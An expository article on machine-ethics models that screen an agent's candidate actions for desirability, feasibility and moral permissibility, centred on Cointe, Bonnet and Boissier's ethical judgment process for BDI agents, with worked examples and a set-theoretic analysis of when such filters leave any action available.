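# Models of moral deliberation that screen actions for desirability, feasibility and moral permissibility

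## Background: agents that deliberate, and three questions about an action

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computer programs and robots behave in morally acceptable ways. One family of designs applies three tests to each action a program might take: whether the action serves the program's goals, whether the program can carry it out, and whether it is morally permissible. The program then chooses among the actions that remain. The fullest version is the ethical judgment process, a four-stage model that Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier published in 2016.

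The practical motive for these models is that machines now make decisions people used to make. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue that the need for moral standards extends well beyond military robots to machines that look after old people and children.

The three tests correspond to everyday questions: do I want to do this, can I do it, and may I do it? Suppose a woman has to catch a train at 8.10 and the station is three kilometres away. She hates riding her own bicycle because it is heavy and uncomfortable, and it is at the repair shop. Her neighbour, who is abroad, has left a bicycle unlocked against the fence.

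| Action | Does she want to? | Can she? | May she? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the neighbour's bicycle without asking | yes | yes | no |
| Drive off in the neighbour's locked car | yes | no | no |
| Let the air out of the neighbour's tyres | no | yes | no |
| Cycle on her own bicycle | no | no | yes |
| Take a taxi, when none is free | yes | no | yes |
| Stay at home and miss the train | no | yes | yes |
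| Accept a lift from a colleague | yes | yes | yes |

For the locked car, the tyres and her own bicycle, the answer is yes to one question and no to the other two. No answer follows from the others, so a designer has to give a program goals to answer the first question, beliefs about the circumstances to answer the second, and moral rules or values to answer the third. Every action the woman considers is a candidate action. The desirable actions are the candidates she wants, and the feasible actions are the ones she believes she can carry out.

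### How a BDI agent chooses

A program can handle the first two questions if it keeps explicit records of its goals and the statements it treats as true. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is such a program. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. In a program, these terms from everyday psychology label data. A belief is a stored statement such as "no taxi is free", a desire is a stored goal, and an intention is a goal that the program has adopted and is now pursuing.

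Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, set out the cycle through which such an agent runs. With B for the beliefs, D for the desires, I for the intentions and p for the latest input from the sensors, it has three steps:

- B ← revise(B, p)
- D ← options(B, I)
- I ← filter(B, D, I)

The first step is belief revision. The program combines new input with its old beliefs and removes contradictions, so that a message from the taxi firm replaces the belief that a taxi is on its way. The next step is option generation, in which the program uses its beliefs and current intentions to produce desires, the goals it might now pursue. Desires can conflict with one another. For example, an agent can desire both to stay in a warm bed and to catch an early train. The filter then picks the desires that the agent believes it can achieve and turns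 them into intentions, which must be consistent with one another. The program selects a plan for each intention, sends the plan's commands to the motors or the screen, and starts the cycle again.

Two features of the cycle matter for any moral test added to it. First, the agent judges feasibility by its beliefs, which may be incomplete or wrong. An agent that relies on an outdated taxi listing, for example, will count a taxi ride as feasible and then fail to get one. Second, in most implementations programmers write the library of plans in advance, so even a good moral test can choose only among the plans in that library.

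Researchers still work on BDI agents. Agiollo and Omicini count dozens of new frameworks a year that add machine learning to them. They also warn against a tendency to drop explicit beliefs, desires and intentions as unnecessary once a learned model takes over their function. This would be a loss for screening, because a test that refers to what an agent wants and believes needs a record of both.

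### Bratman's filter

The filtering step originates in the philosophy of action, in work on why people form intentions about the future when they could leave every decision to the last moment. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time that may not be available later, and people need to coordinate with others and among their own activities. An intention settles a matter in advance and so limits what else is worth considering. Bratman calls this limit a "filter of admissibility".

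His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before weighing any options. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he compares these on speed, convenience and cost.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, had already turned the idea into a design for an artificial agent. One component proposes ways to complete the agent's existing plans, and another proposes options in response to changes in its surroundings. A compatibility filter then removes any option that the agent could not carry out alongside its existing plans in a world where its beliefs are true. The agent deliberates over the remaining options, weighing them against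 each other and forming new intentions. The filter has to use less computation than the deliberation it saves. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a quick filter will sometimes let through an option that conflicts with a plan and sometimes block one that does not.

A second mechanism, the filter override, lists conditions under which the agent considers an option even though it failed the filter. In their example, Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment, arrives at a terminal intending to replace its picture tube and finds that the contrast control is off. Turning it up conflicts with the intention to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that the override makes Rosie reconsider and change the plan. In another version, Rosie discovers that the old tube is repairable, deliberates at length, and settles on a repair that is too slight an improvement over replacement to justify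 the deliberation. A more sensitive override leads to more wasted deliberation of this kind but misses fewer opportunities.

The filter checks an option against the agent's plans and beliefs, not against moral standards, and Bratman assumes that practical rationality fundamentally consists in satisfying rational desires. A burglar who plans to rob a house on Saturday night can use the same filter. It would rule out accepting a dinner invitation for that evening and allow buying a crowbar. It would also rule out staying at home out of decency, because that conflicts with the plan.

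The override is a further reason not to substitute a consistency filter for a moral one. A plan should give way when a sufficiently attractive alternative turns up, but a moral prohibition that gave way on the same terms would stop only actions the agent had little interest in. The standard BDI cycle therefore covers whether an action is desirable and feasible, and a designer who also cares whether it is morally permissible has to add something.

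### The moral vocabulary

Part of what designers have added comes from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. It can make do with one basic term. Let P(a) mean that a set of rules permits action a. The rules forbid a when they do not permit it, and they make a obligatory when they do not permit leaving it undone:

- forbidden: F(a) = ¬P(a)
- obligatory: O(a) = ¬P(¬a)

The woman's moral rules forbid taking the bicycle. They permit both accepting the lift and staying at home, so neither is obligatory. If she had promised to meet a sick friend off that train, getting to the station might become obligatory, though how she got there would still be up to her. Obligation also links the third question to the second because, on the principle philosophers call "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do.

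Moral philosophers distinguish a theory of the good from a theory of the right, because whether an action is good is a separate question from whether it is permitted. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) keep this distinction in their work on models for ethical agents, *Ethics and autonomous agents*. A theory of the good consists of the values and rules that say which actions are morally good or bad. In a screening model, the moral actions are the candidates that this theory rates as good. A theory of the right consists of the principles that say which action it is right to do, given what is good, wanted and feasible. For example, a woman who stops to help a stranger carry a pram up the station steps may miss the friend she promised to meet. Helping and keeping the promise are both good, so judging that helping is good does not yet tell her what to do.

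*Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) describes the three broad types of ethical theory from the point of view of someone building agents. Consequentialist approaches judge an action only by its consequences. Deontological approaches judge it by whether it conforms to a set of rules, regardless of its consequences. Virtue ethics judges it by the virtues or vices it exemplifies.

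A designer who picks one of these has not yet determined what the agent will do. Bench-Capon works through a version of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which agents either work in summer and store food or play and have none. In winter a player dies unless a worker gives food away. If pleasure is the only good, the immediate consequences favour play. Everybody dies if everybody plays, but he finds no conclusive argument from this for putting the community's interest above one's own. To reach the verdict that an agent should work, he has to bring in Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which ranks food above the satisfactions of play. The verdict therefore depends on how goods are ranked as well as on the decision to judge by consequences. He also notes that rules can conflict and that nobody can list all their exceptions in advance.

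### Double effect

Some actions do good and harm at once, and for these many philosophers turn to the doctrine of double effect. In plain words, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing something good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives four traditional conditions:

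- The action in itself is good or at least morally neutral.
- The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
- The good is important enough to justify accepting the harm.

In the usual medical illustration, two doctors each give a dying patient the same large dose of morphine. One means to relieve pain and foresees that the patient will die sooner, which the doctrine may allow, while the other means to cause the death, which the doctrine rules out. According to the encyclopedia, the premise that opioid pain relief tends to hasten death is mistaken, so the case is only a schematic example. Foreseeing a harm without intending it is not enough to excuse it, although the doctrine is commonly misread that way. A lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones would fail the fourth condition whatever the doctor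 intended.

The doctrine appeals to designers of agents because agents can represent their intentions explicitly. Bratman's *Intention, Plans and Practical Reason*, which develops his theory of planning, discusses the difference between what a person intends and what she merely expects. A program that records which effects of its plan are goals, which are means and which are by-products has the information needed to check the second and third conditions, and computer scientists have written formal versions of the doctrine that check plans in this way.

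The records do not remove the philosophical difficulty, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "problem of closeness", which is that some harms are so close to the means that it is hard to deny the agent intended them too. Someone has to decide whether a program records such a harm as part of the means or as a by-product, and the verdict may depend on that choice.

### Earlier designs with moral limits

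Before the ethical judgment process was introduced, designers mostly added morality to agents as rules about what not to do. Vincent Wiegel did this within the BDI model at Delft University of Technology. *SophoLab*, his 2007 doctoral thesis, shows how to implement negative moral commands for an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, first singly and then in pairs. Such commands can limit what an agent wants or intends before any particular action comes up.

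The thesis also develops a logic that combines duty, knowledge and action, and applies it to software agents that handle private information, using an insurance case as the test. Wiegel states in one of the propositions he submitted for his defence that such combined logics are excellent for modelling required moral behaviour but of little use for implementing it.

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech worked on armed robots and put the moral check at the end of the process. Nallur's survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) lists three options in Arkin's architecture: a governor that blocks unethical actions, a behavioural control that constrains plans as the robot forms them, and an adaptor that converts unethical actions into ethical ones.

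The governor prototype sits between the robot's ordinary controller and its weapons. When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first checks the prohibitions derived from the laws of war and the mission's orders. One of them applies if the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack. If none applies, it looks for an obligation, meaning a rule of engagement that requires force in this situation, and suppresses the attack if there is none. This is stricter than the everyday sense of "may", in which the absence of a prohibition is enough. If the attack passes both checks, the program then searches for the weapon and firing position with the least expected damage.

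Nallur sees two advantages in constraints. A robot that always satisfies a constraint is mathematically certain never to reach the state it excludes, and the system can report which constraint blocked an action. But this certainty depends on the robot's beliefs being correct. Arkin's design assumes that the robot can tell combatants from civilians, and the checks would not catch a mistake about this. Nallur also doubts that any known governor can judge whether an attack is proportionate, and objects that designers have to choose the rules beforehand, which leaves the agent badly prepared for situations nobody anticipated. The governor is also limited as a model of deliberation, because it only vetoes actions that another component has already chosen and does not influence which actions that component considers.

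### What such agents need not claim

Words like "desire" and "moral judgment" can suggest that a screened agent has moral motives. Bench-Capon avoids this by distinguishing between weakly and strongly ethical agents. A weakly ethical agent behaves in a way that people would consider ethical in a human being. Its designers supply the ethical theory by choosing the rules or values, and the agent does not follow them for the sake of morality. A strongly ethical agent would do its own ethical reasoning, which would raise questions about its motives and mental states. Bench-Capon thinks that weakly ethical agents are feasible now and that strongly ethical ones belong to a perhaps distant future. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, similarly find it less pressing to ask whether a machine can be a moral agent than what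 kind of ethical decision-making it can do.

Screening models only partly fit the category of weakly ethical agents. A BDI agent that compares its options with stored moral rules and combines the results does some moral reasoning itself, which is more than Bench-Capon expects of a weakly ethical agent. But people still write the rules, and the models work the same way whether or not the agent has any motive to obey those rules.

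## How the ethical judgment process works, step by step

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier's *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) applies the moral test earlier than Arkin's governor does. The agent rates every candidate action morally, including those it does not want or cannot perform, and then reconciles the ratings with its desires and abilities.

Cointe and colleagues built a new model mainly because they want agents to use more than one principle and to judge each other's conduct. Programmers had already written principles such as double effect in logic, but each program judged options by only one principle, which sometimes fails to separate two options. In such a case, which Cointe and colleagues call a dilemma, they want the agent to turn to further principles. For agents to judge each other, the model must keep separate records of values, rules and principles,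 so that one agent can replace its own with another's. The model leaves out emotions so that an observer can justify or criticise a decision by going through the reasoning behind it.

The model has four stages and a shared vocabulary:

- EJP = ⟨AP, EP, GP, RP, O⟩

The awareness process (AP) forms beliefs and desires. The evaluation process (EP) finds the desirable actions and the feasible ones, the goodness process (GP) finds the moral ones, and the rightness process (RP) selects the rightful ones. The vocabulary, or ontology (O), lists the names of moral values, such as generosity, and the ratings that a rule may assign, such as good and evil. Cointe and colleagues specify each function's inputs and outputs but let programmers choose how to implement it. For simplicity, they consider only single, immediate actions.

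### From the state of the world to two sets of actions

The awareness process uses a situation assessment function, SA, to turn the state of the world W into beliefs B and desires D:

- SA : W → 2^(B ∪ D)

2^X is the set of all subsets of X, so SA picks one set of beliefs and desires from all those the agent could have.

The evaluation process then takes up the candidate actions A. Each action is a pair, made up of the conditions under which the agent can perform it and the consequences it will have. In a demonstration with Robin Hood as the agent, for example, giving has the condition that the giver is not poor, and the consequences that the recipient becomes rich and the giver poor. Two functions work on these descriptions:

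- DE : 2^D × 2^A → 2^(A_d)
- CE : 2^B × 2^A → 2^(A_c)

Desirability evaluation (DE) puts an action in A_d if the agent desires the action itself or one of its consequences. For example, courting Marian is desirable to Robin Hood because he desires the action itself, while any action that would make Prince John rich is desirable to him because he desires to be rich. Capability evaluation (CE) puts an action in A_c if the agent's beliefs satisfy the action's conditions.

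The CE function does not take desires as input, so wanting a taxi does not make one available. DE does not use beliefs about the current situation, so the woman with a train to catch can still desire a taxi when none is free.

### Values, rules and the moral actions

The goodness process has a longer list of inputs. Its moral evaluation function, ME, uses desires, beliefs and actions together with two stores of moral knowledge, the value supports (VS) and the moral rules (MR):

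- ME : 2^D × 2^B × 2^A × 2^VS × 2^MR → 2^(A_m)

A value support has the form ⟨⟨a, w⟩, v⟩, which means that doing a in situation w promotes the value v. Cointe and colleagues give these examples, in which α is any agent and φ any statement:

- ⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩
- ⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {belief(φ)}⟩, honesty⟩

Giving to an agent one believes to be poor supports generosity, and telling somebody what one believes supports honesty. Several kinds of action can support the same value. Correcting someone's false belief might also support honesty, since keeping quiet would be a lie by omission.

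A moral rule has the form ⟨w, ⟨a, v⟩, m⟩. In situation w, it gives the rating m to an action a, to a value v, or to both together. An underscore marks an empty slot:

- ⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩
- ⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩

The first of these rules rates killing a human as immoral without mentioning any value. The other rates honesty towards a liar as quite good but doesn't mention an action, so the agent needs a value support to apply it. Suppose the agent believes that Paul is a liar and that the bridge is closed. The value support for honesty links telling Paul about the bridge to honesty, so the agent applies the rule and concludes that telling him is quite good.

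Details of the encoding can change a verdict. Cointe and colleagues paraphrase their support for honesty as not saying anything incompatible with one's beliefs, which would make a silent agent honest. But the formula covers only the act of telling someone what one believes, so it doesn't support silence. A programmer who wanted silence to count as honest would have to add another entry.

A_m also leaves out detail from the ratings, because an action is either in the set or outside it. Boissier and colleagues define A_m as the set of actions that satisfy at least one moral rule, so an action in A_m can still break another rule. This happens in Cointe and colleagues' simulated market, where trading shares in a nuclear energy company is moral because it helps fight climate change and immoral because it works against renewable energy. They acknowledge that the 2016 model has no degrees of desire,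 capability or rightfulness.

A_m also differs from the set of actions an agent is permitted to take, because it includes only actions that some rule rates as good. Accepting a lift from a colleague breaks no rule, but without a rule that rates it as good, it does not belong to A_m. If the store contains only prohibitions, A_m is empty, even if the agent has many harmless actions available.

### Why moral actions need not be wanted or possible

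In a footnote, Cointe and colleagues state that A_m is not a subset of A_d ∪ A_c, because an action may be moral in itself even if the agent neither desires it nor can do it. Their later French article gives the example of saving the world. The definitions allow this because ME takes all of A as input, not the output of DE or CE.

If the model applied its moral rules only to desirable actions, the agent could never find a moral reason to do something it did not want to do. A woman who would rather not stop to help a stranger with a pram, for example, would never rate helping as good. If the model applied the rules only to feasible actions, an action's moral rating would change with the agent's abilities. Helping would stop being good when the woman sprained her wrist, even though only her ability to help had changed. Agents would also find it harder to judge others whose abilities differ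 from their own.

Moral ratings can still depend on desires, because the situation w in a value support or a rule may contain desires as well as beliefs. For example, a designer could write a rule that rates a gift as moral only if the giver desires nothing in return.

### Virtue, duty and consequence as rules

The same format has to serve all three broad types of ethical theory. Cointe and colleagues express a virtue approach through general rules about values, such as "being generous is good". They express a deontological approach through specific rules about actions, such as the rule in the American code of ethics that journalists should refuse favoured treatment to advertisers and donors. They express a consequentialist approach through rules about states and consequences, such as the rule in the French code of medical ethics that physicians must avoid, even outside their work, any act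 likely to discredit the profession.

A general rule and a specific rule can apply to the same act. For example, "Justice is good" covers many situations, while a rule against considering a murderer's religion or skin colour when judging him covers few. The definitions do not let the specific rule override the general one, so the agent may have to resolve conflicting ratings at the next stage.

The consequentialist example is the least convincing, since it reads like another professional duty. This is partly because a moral rule has slots for a situation, an action and a value, but none for the situation that the action would bring about. A program could still look up the consequences, since each action has a list of them.

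Bonnet (2023), in *Introduction to ethics in artificial agents*, presents a later form of the model that fills this gap. Value supports and moral rules now both include the situation after the action, and the agent works out which values each action promotes or demotes before it applies the rules. He encodes one rule for each approach:

| Approach | Action | Situation before | Situation after | Value promoted | Rating |
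|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | any | any | any | generosity | highly moral |
| Duty | give to a | a is poor | any | none required | moral |
| Consequence | any | another action is impossible | that action is possible and highly moral | none required | moral |

The consequentialist rule rates an action as moral if it makes some other, highly moral action possible. Driving a doctor to an accident could qualify, whatever values the driving itself promotes.

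The extra slot also changes which actions count as generous. In the 2016 version, giving to a poor agent supports generosity even if the gift is a penny and the recipient stays poor. Bonnet's version credits any action that lifts an agent out of poverty, so it would count offering a poor agent a well-paid job as generous, but not the gift of a penny.

### Principles and the order over them

By this point the agent has three sets of actions that may overlap or conflict. The rightness process reconciles them, using a store of ethical principles P and a preference order ≻e over those principles:

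- RP = ⟨P, ≻e, A_r, EE, J⟩
- EE : 2^(A_d) × 2^(A_c) × 2^(A_m) × 2^P → 2^E, where E = A × P × {⊤, ⊥}
- J : 2^E × 2^(≻e) → 2^(A_r)

The ethics evaluation function, EE, applies every principle to every action and records each verdict, ⊤ for right or ⊥ for wrong, in a table with a row for each action and a column for each principle. The judgment function, J, uses this table and the preference order to determine the rightful actions, A_r.

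An action outside A_d or A_m still gets a row in the table, and the principles determine what happens to it. The process therefore doesn't filter actions by desirability, feasibility and morality in sequence. A designer who wants to rule out every infeasible action has to write that rule into the principles.

Applying principles also requires more information than the three sets contain. A principle against breaking any moral rule cannot be applied using A_m alone, because an action in A_m may satisfy one rule and break another. The definition of a principle therefore gives it access to the agent's beliefs, desires, rules and values, although the formula for EE lists only the three sets and the principles.

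*Multiagent Based Ethical Asset Management* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) uses a pair of principles that works well for the woman and her train. The preferred principle accepts an action that is possible, moral, not immoral and desired. The fallback principle is the same except that it does not require the action to be moral. If her only moral rule is that interfering with other people's property is immoral, no action satisfies the preferred principle, because no rule rates anything as moral. The fallback principle accepts only the lift, which is therefore the rightful action. Using the neighbour's bicycle or car would be immoral, the taxi and her own bicycle are not available, and she does not want to stay at home or let down anyone's tyres.

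In these slides, the process produces intentions instead of A_r. The moral stages replace the step in which an ordinary BDI agent selects its intentions, and the agent acts directly on these intentions.

When several actions satisfy the preferred principle, Cointe and colleagues use a lexicographic tie-break. J compares each pair of actions one principle at a time, from the most preferred to the least. At the first principle on which the verdicts differ, the action marked right beats the one marked wrong, no matter how many lower principles favor the other action. A_r then contains the actions that no other action beats.

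### What the 2017 version changed

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) present the model again, in French and at greater length, in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI*. The stages are the same, but some definitions are more precise.

In the 2016 version, the preference order over principles could be partial or total. A partial order may leave two principles unranked. If one action satisfies only the first of these and another only the second, the tie-break cannot choose between them. The 2017 version requires a total order, which ranks every principle above or below every other. Actions can then tie only if they have the same verdict on every principle.

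The 2017 French article also says that an action can be desirable and undesirable at once. An action is undesirable if the agent wants it, or one of its consequences, not to happen. For example, the woman's own bicycle would get her to the station, which she wants, but she hates riding it. A single yes or no would hide this conflict. With separate entries, one principle can accept any action that has something desirable about it, while a stricter one can require that nothing about it is undesirable. Cointe and colleagues had already drawn this distinction in the 2016 Robin Hood program, so the 2017 article brings the definitions into line with the code. The article adds that an action could be desirable as a step towards another. For instance, phoning the colleague is desirable if the woman has to call to get the lift.

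The third clarification concerns the rating "amoral", which the 2016 paper lists between "moral" and "immoral" without explaining it. In 2017, Cointe and colleagues use it to mean that an action is morally neutral, which they distinguish from having no knowledge about the action's morality. An agent with no rule that applies to a purchase leaves it unrated, and the purchase may be very harmful. A principle that accepts whatever is "not immoral" would accept both this purchase and one rated amoral, so a cautious designer would have to write a principle that requires the action to have a rating.

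Finally, the 2017 French article is more explicit that whether an action is right depends on the alternatives. Both versions use the example of a starving orphan who steals an apple, which is immoral but, many people would say, right. The French version adds that the theft stops being right if the orphan could get the apple honestly, because a better option is then available, even though the rating of theft stays the same.

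### The murderer at the door

Cointe and colleagues test the rightness process on a case adapted from Benjamin Constant, who used it against Kant's categorical imperative. In this case, A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A. C asks B where A is and threatens to kill B if B does not cooperate. B knows the answer and can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer.

In the 2016 version by Cointe and colleagues, B has two moral rules, to prevent murders and not to lie, and one desire, to avoid trouble with C. B also has three principles. A permissive principle (P1) accepts any possible action that at least one moral rule or desire supports. A strict principle (P2) rejects any action that a moral rule forbids. The last principle (P3) is the doctrine of double effect. The published verdicts are:

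| Action | P1: permissive | P2: strict | P3: double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | right | wrong | right |
| Lie | right | wrong | wrong |
| Refuse to answer | right | right | right |

B prefers double effect to the strict principle, and the strict principle to the permissive one. Double effect rules out lying but permits both telling the truth and refusing to answer, so B faces a dilemma unless there is a tie-break. The tie-break applies the strict principle, which makes refusing to answer the rightful action.

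Readers can check most of the table against the description of the case. At least one moral rule supports each action, so all three actions satisfy the permissive principle. Telling the truth helps a murderer and lying breaks the rule against lies, so both fail the strict principle. The verdict that refusing satisfies the strict principle is less secure, because refusing also leads to a murder, B's, if C carries out the threat. If Cointe and colleagues had counted this as a breach of the rule to prevent murders, refusing would have failed the strict principle and tied with telling the truth on all three principles.

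They enter the verdicts on double effect by hand. A footnote lists the doctrine's four conditions, but they do not apply these to the three actions. Lying plausibly fails the condition that the act be good or neutral in itself, but it is harder to see why betraying A passes. Bonnet reproduces a short program for double effect from Fiona Berreby's 2018 doctoral thesis, which gives an idea of what deriving the verdicts would take. The program forbids an action that is bad in itself, an action with a bad effect that in turn causes a good one, and an action that fails a comparison of benefits and harms. To apply it here, somebody would have to specify whether B stays safe because C has killed A or because B has answered, and how B's life weighs against A's. The refusal raises similar questions.

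Some hand-written entries affect the outcome more than others. If telling the truth failed double effect, the process would select refusing without a tie-break, but if refusing failed it and telling the truth still passed, the process would select telling C where A is.

In 2017 Cointe and colleagues drop double effect from the example and reword the rules. It is now immoral to lie or to put others in danger. B knows that C will kill him in A's place if he refuses to answer, but this no longer counts against refusing, because the danger is to B himself. The strict principle now also requires the action to be possible.

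| Action | P1: permissive | P2: strict |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | right | wrong |
| Lie | right | wrong |
| Refuse to answer | right | right |

This time B prefers the permissive principle, which accepts every action, so the strict principle breaks the tie, again in favor of refusing. Cointe and colleagues remark that without the tie-break B might face a dilemma between telling the truth and refusing. That was correct for the 2016 table, but here lying would be tied with them too.

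The agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence than it looks, because refusing is the only action that satisfies every principle in both tables. J would therefore choose it under any ranking of the principles, as long as J applies the tie-break. The ranking determines only how many principles J has to check before choosing, which would be just one if the strict principle came first.

The tie-break matters more, and neither published program implements it. The 2016 code finds the most preferred principle that some action satisfies and returns every action that satisfies it. In Constant's case, it returns both telling the truth and refusing. The 2017 text describes its rules as lexicographic, but as printed they reject an action under a given principle only if another action satisfies a higher principle and fails the given one. No action fails the permissive principle, so on either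 table these rules would return all three actions, including the lie. To get the answer in the text, a programmer has to write the comparison of whole rows separately.

Constant's challenge to Kant concerns the choice between lying and betraying someone, which B can avoid by refusing to answer. If B cannot refuse and the other verdicts stay the same, telling C where A is ranks above lying in the 2016 table, because telling the truth satisfies double effect and lying does not. In the 2017 table, the two options are tied on both principles, and the tie-break cannot resolve the dilemma.

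A different set of principles can rule out refusing to answer, even when B has that option. Bonnet illustrates the later model with a preferred principle that accepts an action if it is possible, desirable and moral by at least one rule, followed by double effect. Refusing to answer does nothing for B's desire to avoid trouble, so it fails the preferred principle. Telling the truth satisfies that principle and, given the 2016 entries, double effect as well, so B would give A away.

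## What the definitions guarantee and what they do not

B keeps silent under one set of principles and gives A away under another, though the model's definitions stay the same. Cointe and colleagues prove no theorems about these definitions. But each stage is a function on sets of actions, so a little logic and counting is enough to work out what the definitions guarantee for any choice of rules and principles, and where a designer has to add something.

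### Strict intersection and ranked principles

The simplest way to combine the three tests is to demand all of them. The permissible options are then the actions in

- A_d ∩ A_c ∩ A_m

Because this set is an intersection, the agent wants every action in it, believes it can perform each one, and has a moral rule that rates each one as good. An action in the set may still break another rule, as trading nuclear shares does in the simulated market. The strictest principle in the Robin Hood program, perfAct (for "perfect"), therefore also requires that the agent have no desire against the action and that no rule rate it as immoral.

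Robin Hood wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich. His moral rule rates giving to the poor as good, and he believes that only Paul is poor. The program tests eleven actions against six principles, in whose names "dut" stands for duty and "des" for desire. The verdicts that Cointe and colleagues publish come to this:

| Principle, most preferred first | Actions it accepts |
|---|---|
| perfAct | none |
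| dutNR | give to Paul |
| desNR | steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |
| dutFst | give to Paul |
| nR | all eleven |
| desFst | steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian |

Under Robin Hood's rule, nothing he wants counts as good, so no action satisfies perfAct, and an agent limited to the intersection would have no options. With ranked principles, the program moves on to dutNR, which accepts only the gift to Paul, so Robin Hood gives even though he has no desire to.

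The fallback weakens the guarantee, because the chosen action may satisfy only the principle the agent falls back on. Morality works as a hard filter if every principle on the list rejects actions that break a moral rule. A judgment function that returns only actions satisfying at least one principle will then never return an action that breaks a rule. If even one principle makes an exception, this is no longer guaranteed, because circumstances can rule out every action the other principles accept. The permissive principle in Constant's case accepts any feasible action that at least one moral rule or desire supports, so it allows any feasible immoral action the agent wants to take.

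This can go wrong even when an innocent option is available. Suppose the woman with a train to catch has her lift cancelled by her colleague. Her only moral rule forbids interfering with other people's property, and she ranks the permissive principle above the strict one, as B does in the 2017 version. The strict principle accepts any feasible action that breaks no rule.

| Action | Permissive (preferred) | Strict |
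|---|---|---|
| Take the neighbour's bicycle | right | wrong |
| Let the air out of the neighbour's tyres | wrong | wrong |
| Stay at home | wrong | right |

Taking the bicycle satisfies the preferred principle, so it is chosen and the strict principle does not affect the choice. If she ranked the strict principle higher, she would stay at home, but only because staying at home happens to break no rule. The example assumes that a rule supports an action only if the action is good under that rule. In Constant's case, Cointe and colleagues also count a rule as supporting an action that merely complies with it. Under that looser definition, staying at home satisfies both principles and is chosen.

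The result also depends on how the judgment function J selects actions. Robin Hood's fifth principle, nR, accepts every action. This does no harm in the 2016 code, because a more preferred principle already accepts the gift to Paul. Under the looser rules printed in the 2017 article, however, nR would make all eleven actions rightful, including stealing from Marian.

Comparing whole rows of verdicts excludes nothing when every action fails every principle. All the rows are then equal, so no action beats another and A_r contains every candidate. A designer who wants a hard filter therefore has to write the moral requirement into every principle and stop J from returning an action that satisfies none of them.

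### When some option is sure to remain

A filter this strict may leave nothing, and the sizes of the three sets show when that is impossible. With n candidates, the desirability test rejects n − |A_d| of them, the feasibility test rejects n − |A_c|, and the moral test rejects n − |A_m|. The tests remove the most actions when no action fails more than one of them, and even then they remove only the sum of these three numbers. Subtracting the sum from n gives

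- |A_d ∩ A_c ∩ A_m| ≥ |A_d| + |A_c| + |A_m| − 2n

If six of eight candidate actions are desirable, six are feasible and five are moral, the tests reject at most 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 actions, so at least one survives. If five are desirable, six are feasible and four are moral, the rejections total 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, which is enough to remove all eight. As many as four actions could still survive if the desirability and feasibility tests reject only actions that the moral test also rejects, but there is no longer a guarantee that any will.

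To guarantee that at least one action passes every test, the total number of rejections across all tests must be smaller than the number of candidates. With three tests, this requires them to pass more than two thirds of the candidates on average. With ten, the average must exceed nine tenths, so a designer who keeps adding requirements soon loses the guarantee.

Even in the small train example, each of the three questions gets a yes for four of the seven actions, so the bound is 12 − 14 = −2, which doesn't guarantee that any action passes all three. Only the lift does, and when the colleague cancels, no action passes. The example also uses the lenient question of whether the woman may do something. If A_m were used instead, the intersection would be empty even before the colleague cancels, because the woman has no rule that rates anything as good.

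Theories of choice can assume that a norm always permits at least one option. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, represent a norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. They require the norm to leave at least one option on every menu. This assumption is reasonable for economists who want to explain choices that people have already made, but the designer of an agent has to show that it is true.

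An agent will do something even when A_r is empty. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. Standing still is in effect a choice, and it may be the worst one if the agent is halfway across a road. A designer can name a default action for such cases, but the default needs a moral assessment like any other action. Robin Hood can always wait, so waiting could be his default, but only one of his six principles, nR, accepts it.

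### Duties the agent does not want

A strict desire filter removes every action the agent does not want, including duties. For the woman who would rather not help the stranger with the pram, helping is feasible and moral but not in A_d, so the intersection excludes it.

What she does depends on how the designer has written the duty. If a rule rates helping as good and no rule covers walking past, she is free to do any other good thing she wants. If the designer has followed deontic logic, in which an action is obligatory when the rules forbid leaving it undone, the moral test rejects every alternative to helping. The desire test rejects helping, so no option passes both. The second outcome is harder for the program to handle but probably safer, because having no options left alerts the designer to the conflict.

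Robin Hood's ranking partly solves the problem. Giving to Paul satisfies the principle dutNR even though Robin does not want to give, but perfAct still ranks higher. If a further rule rated courting Marian as good, courting her would satisfy perfAct, and Paul would get nothing. Under a fallback principle like dutNR, the agent performs an unwanted duty only when there is no good action he wants to perform instead.

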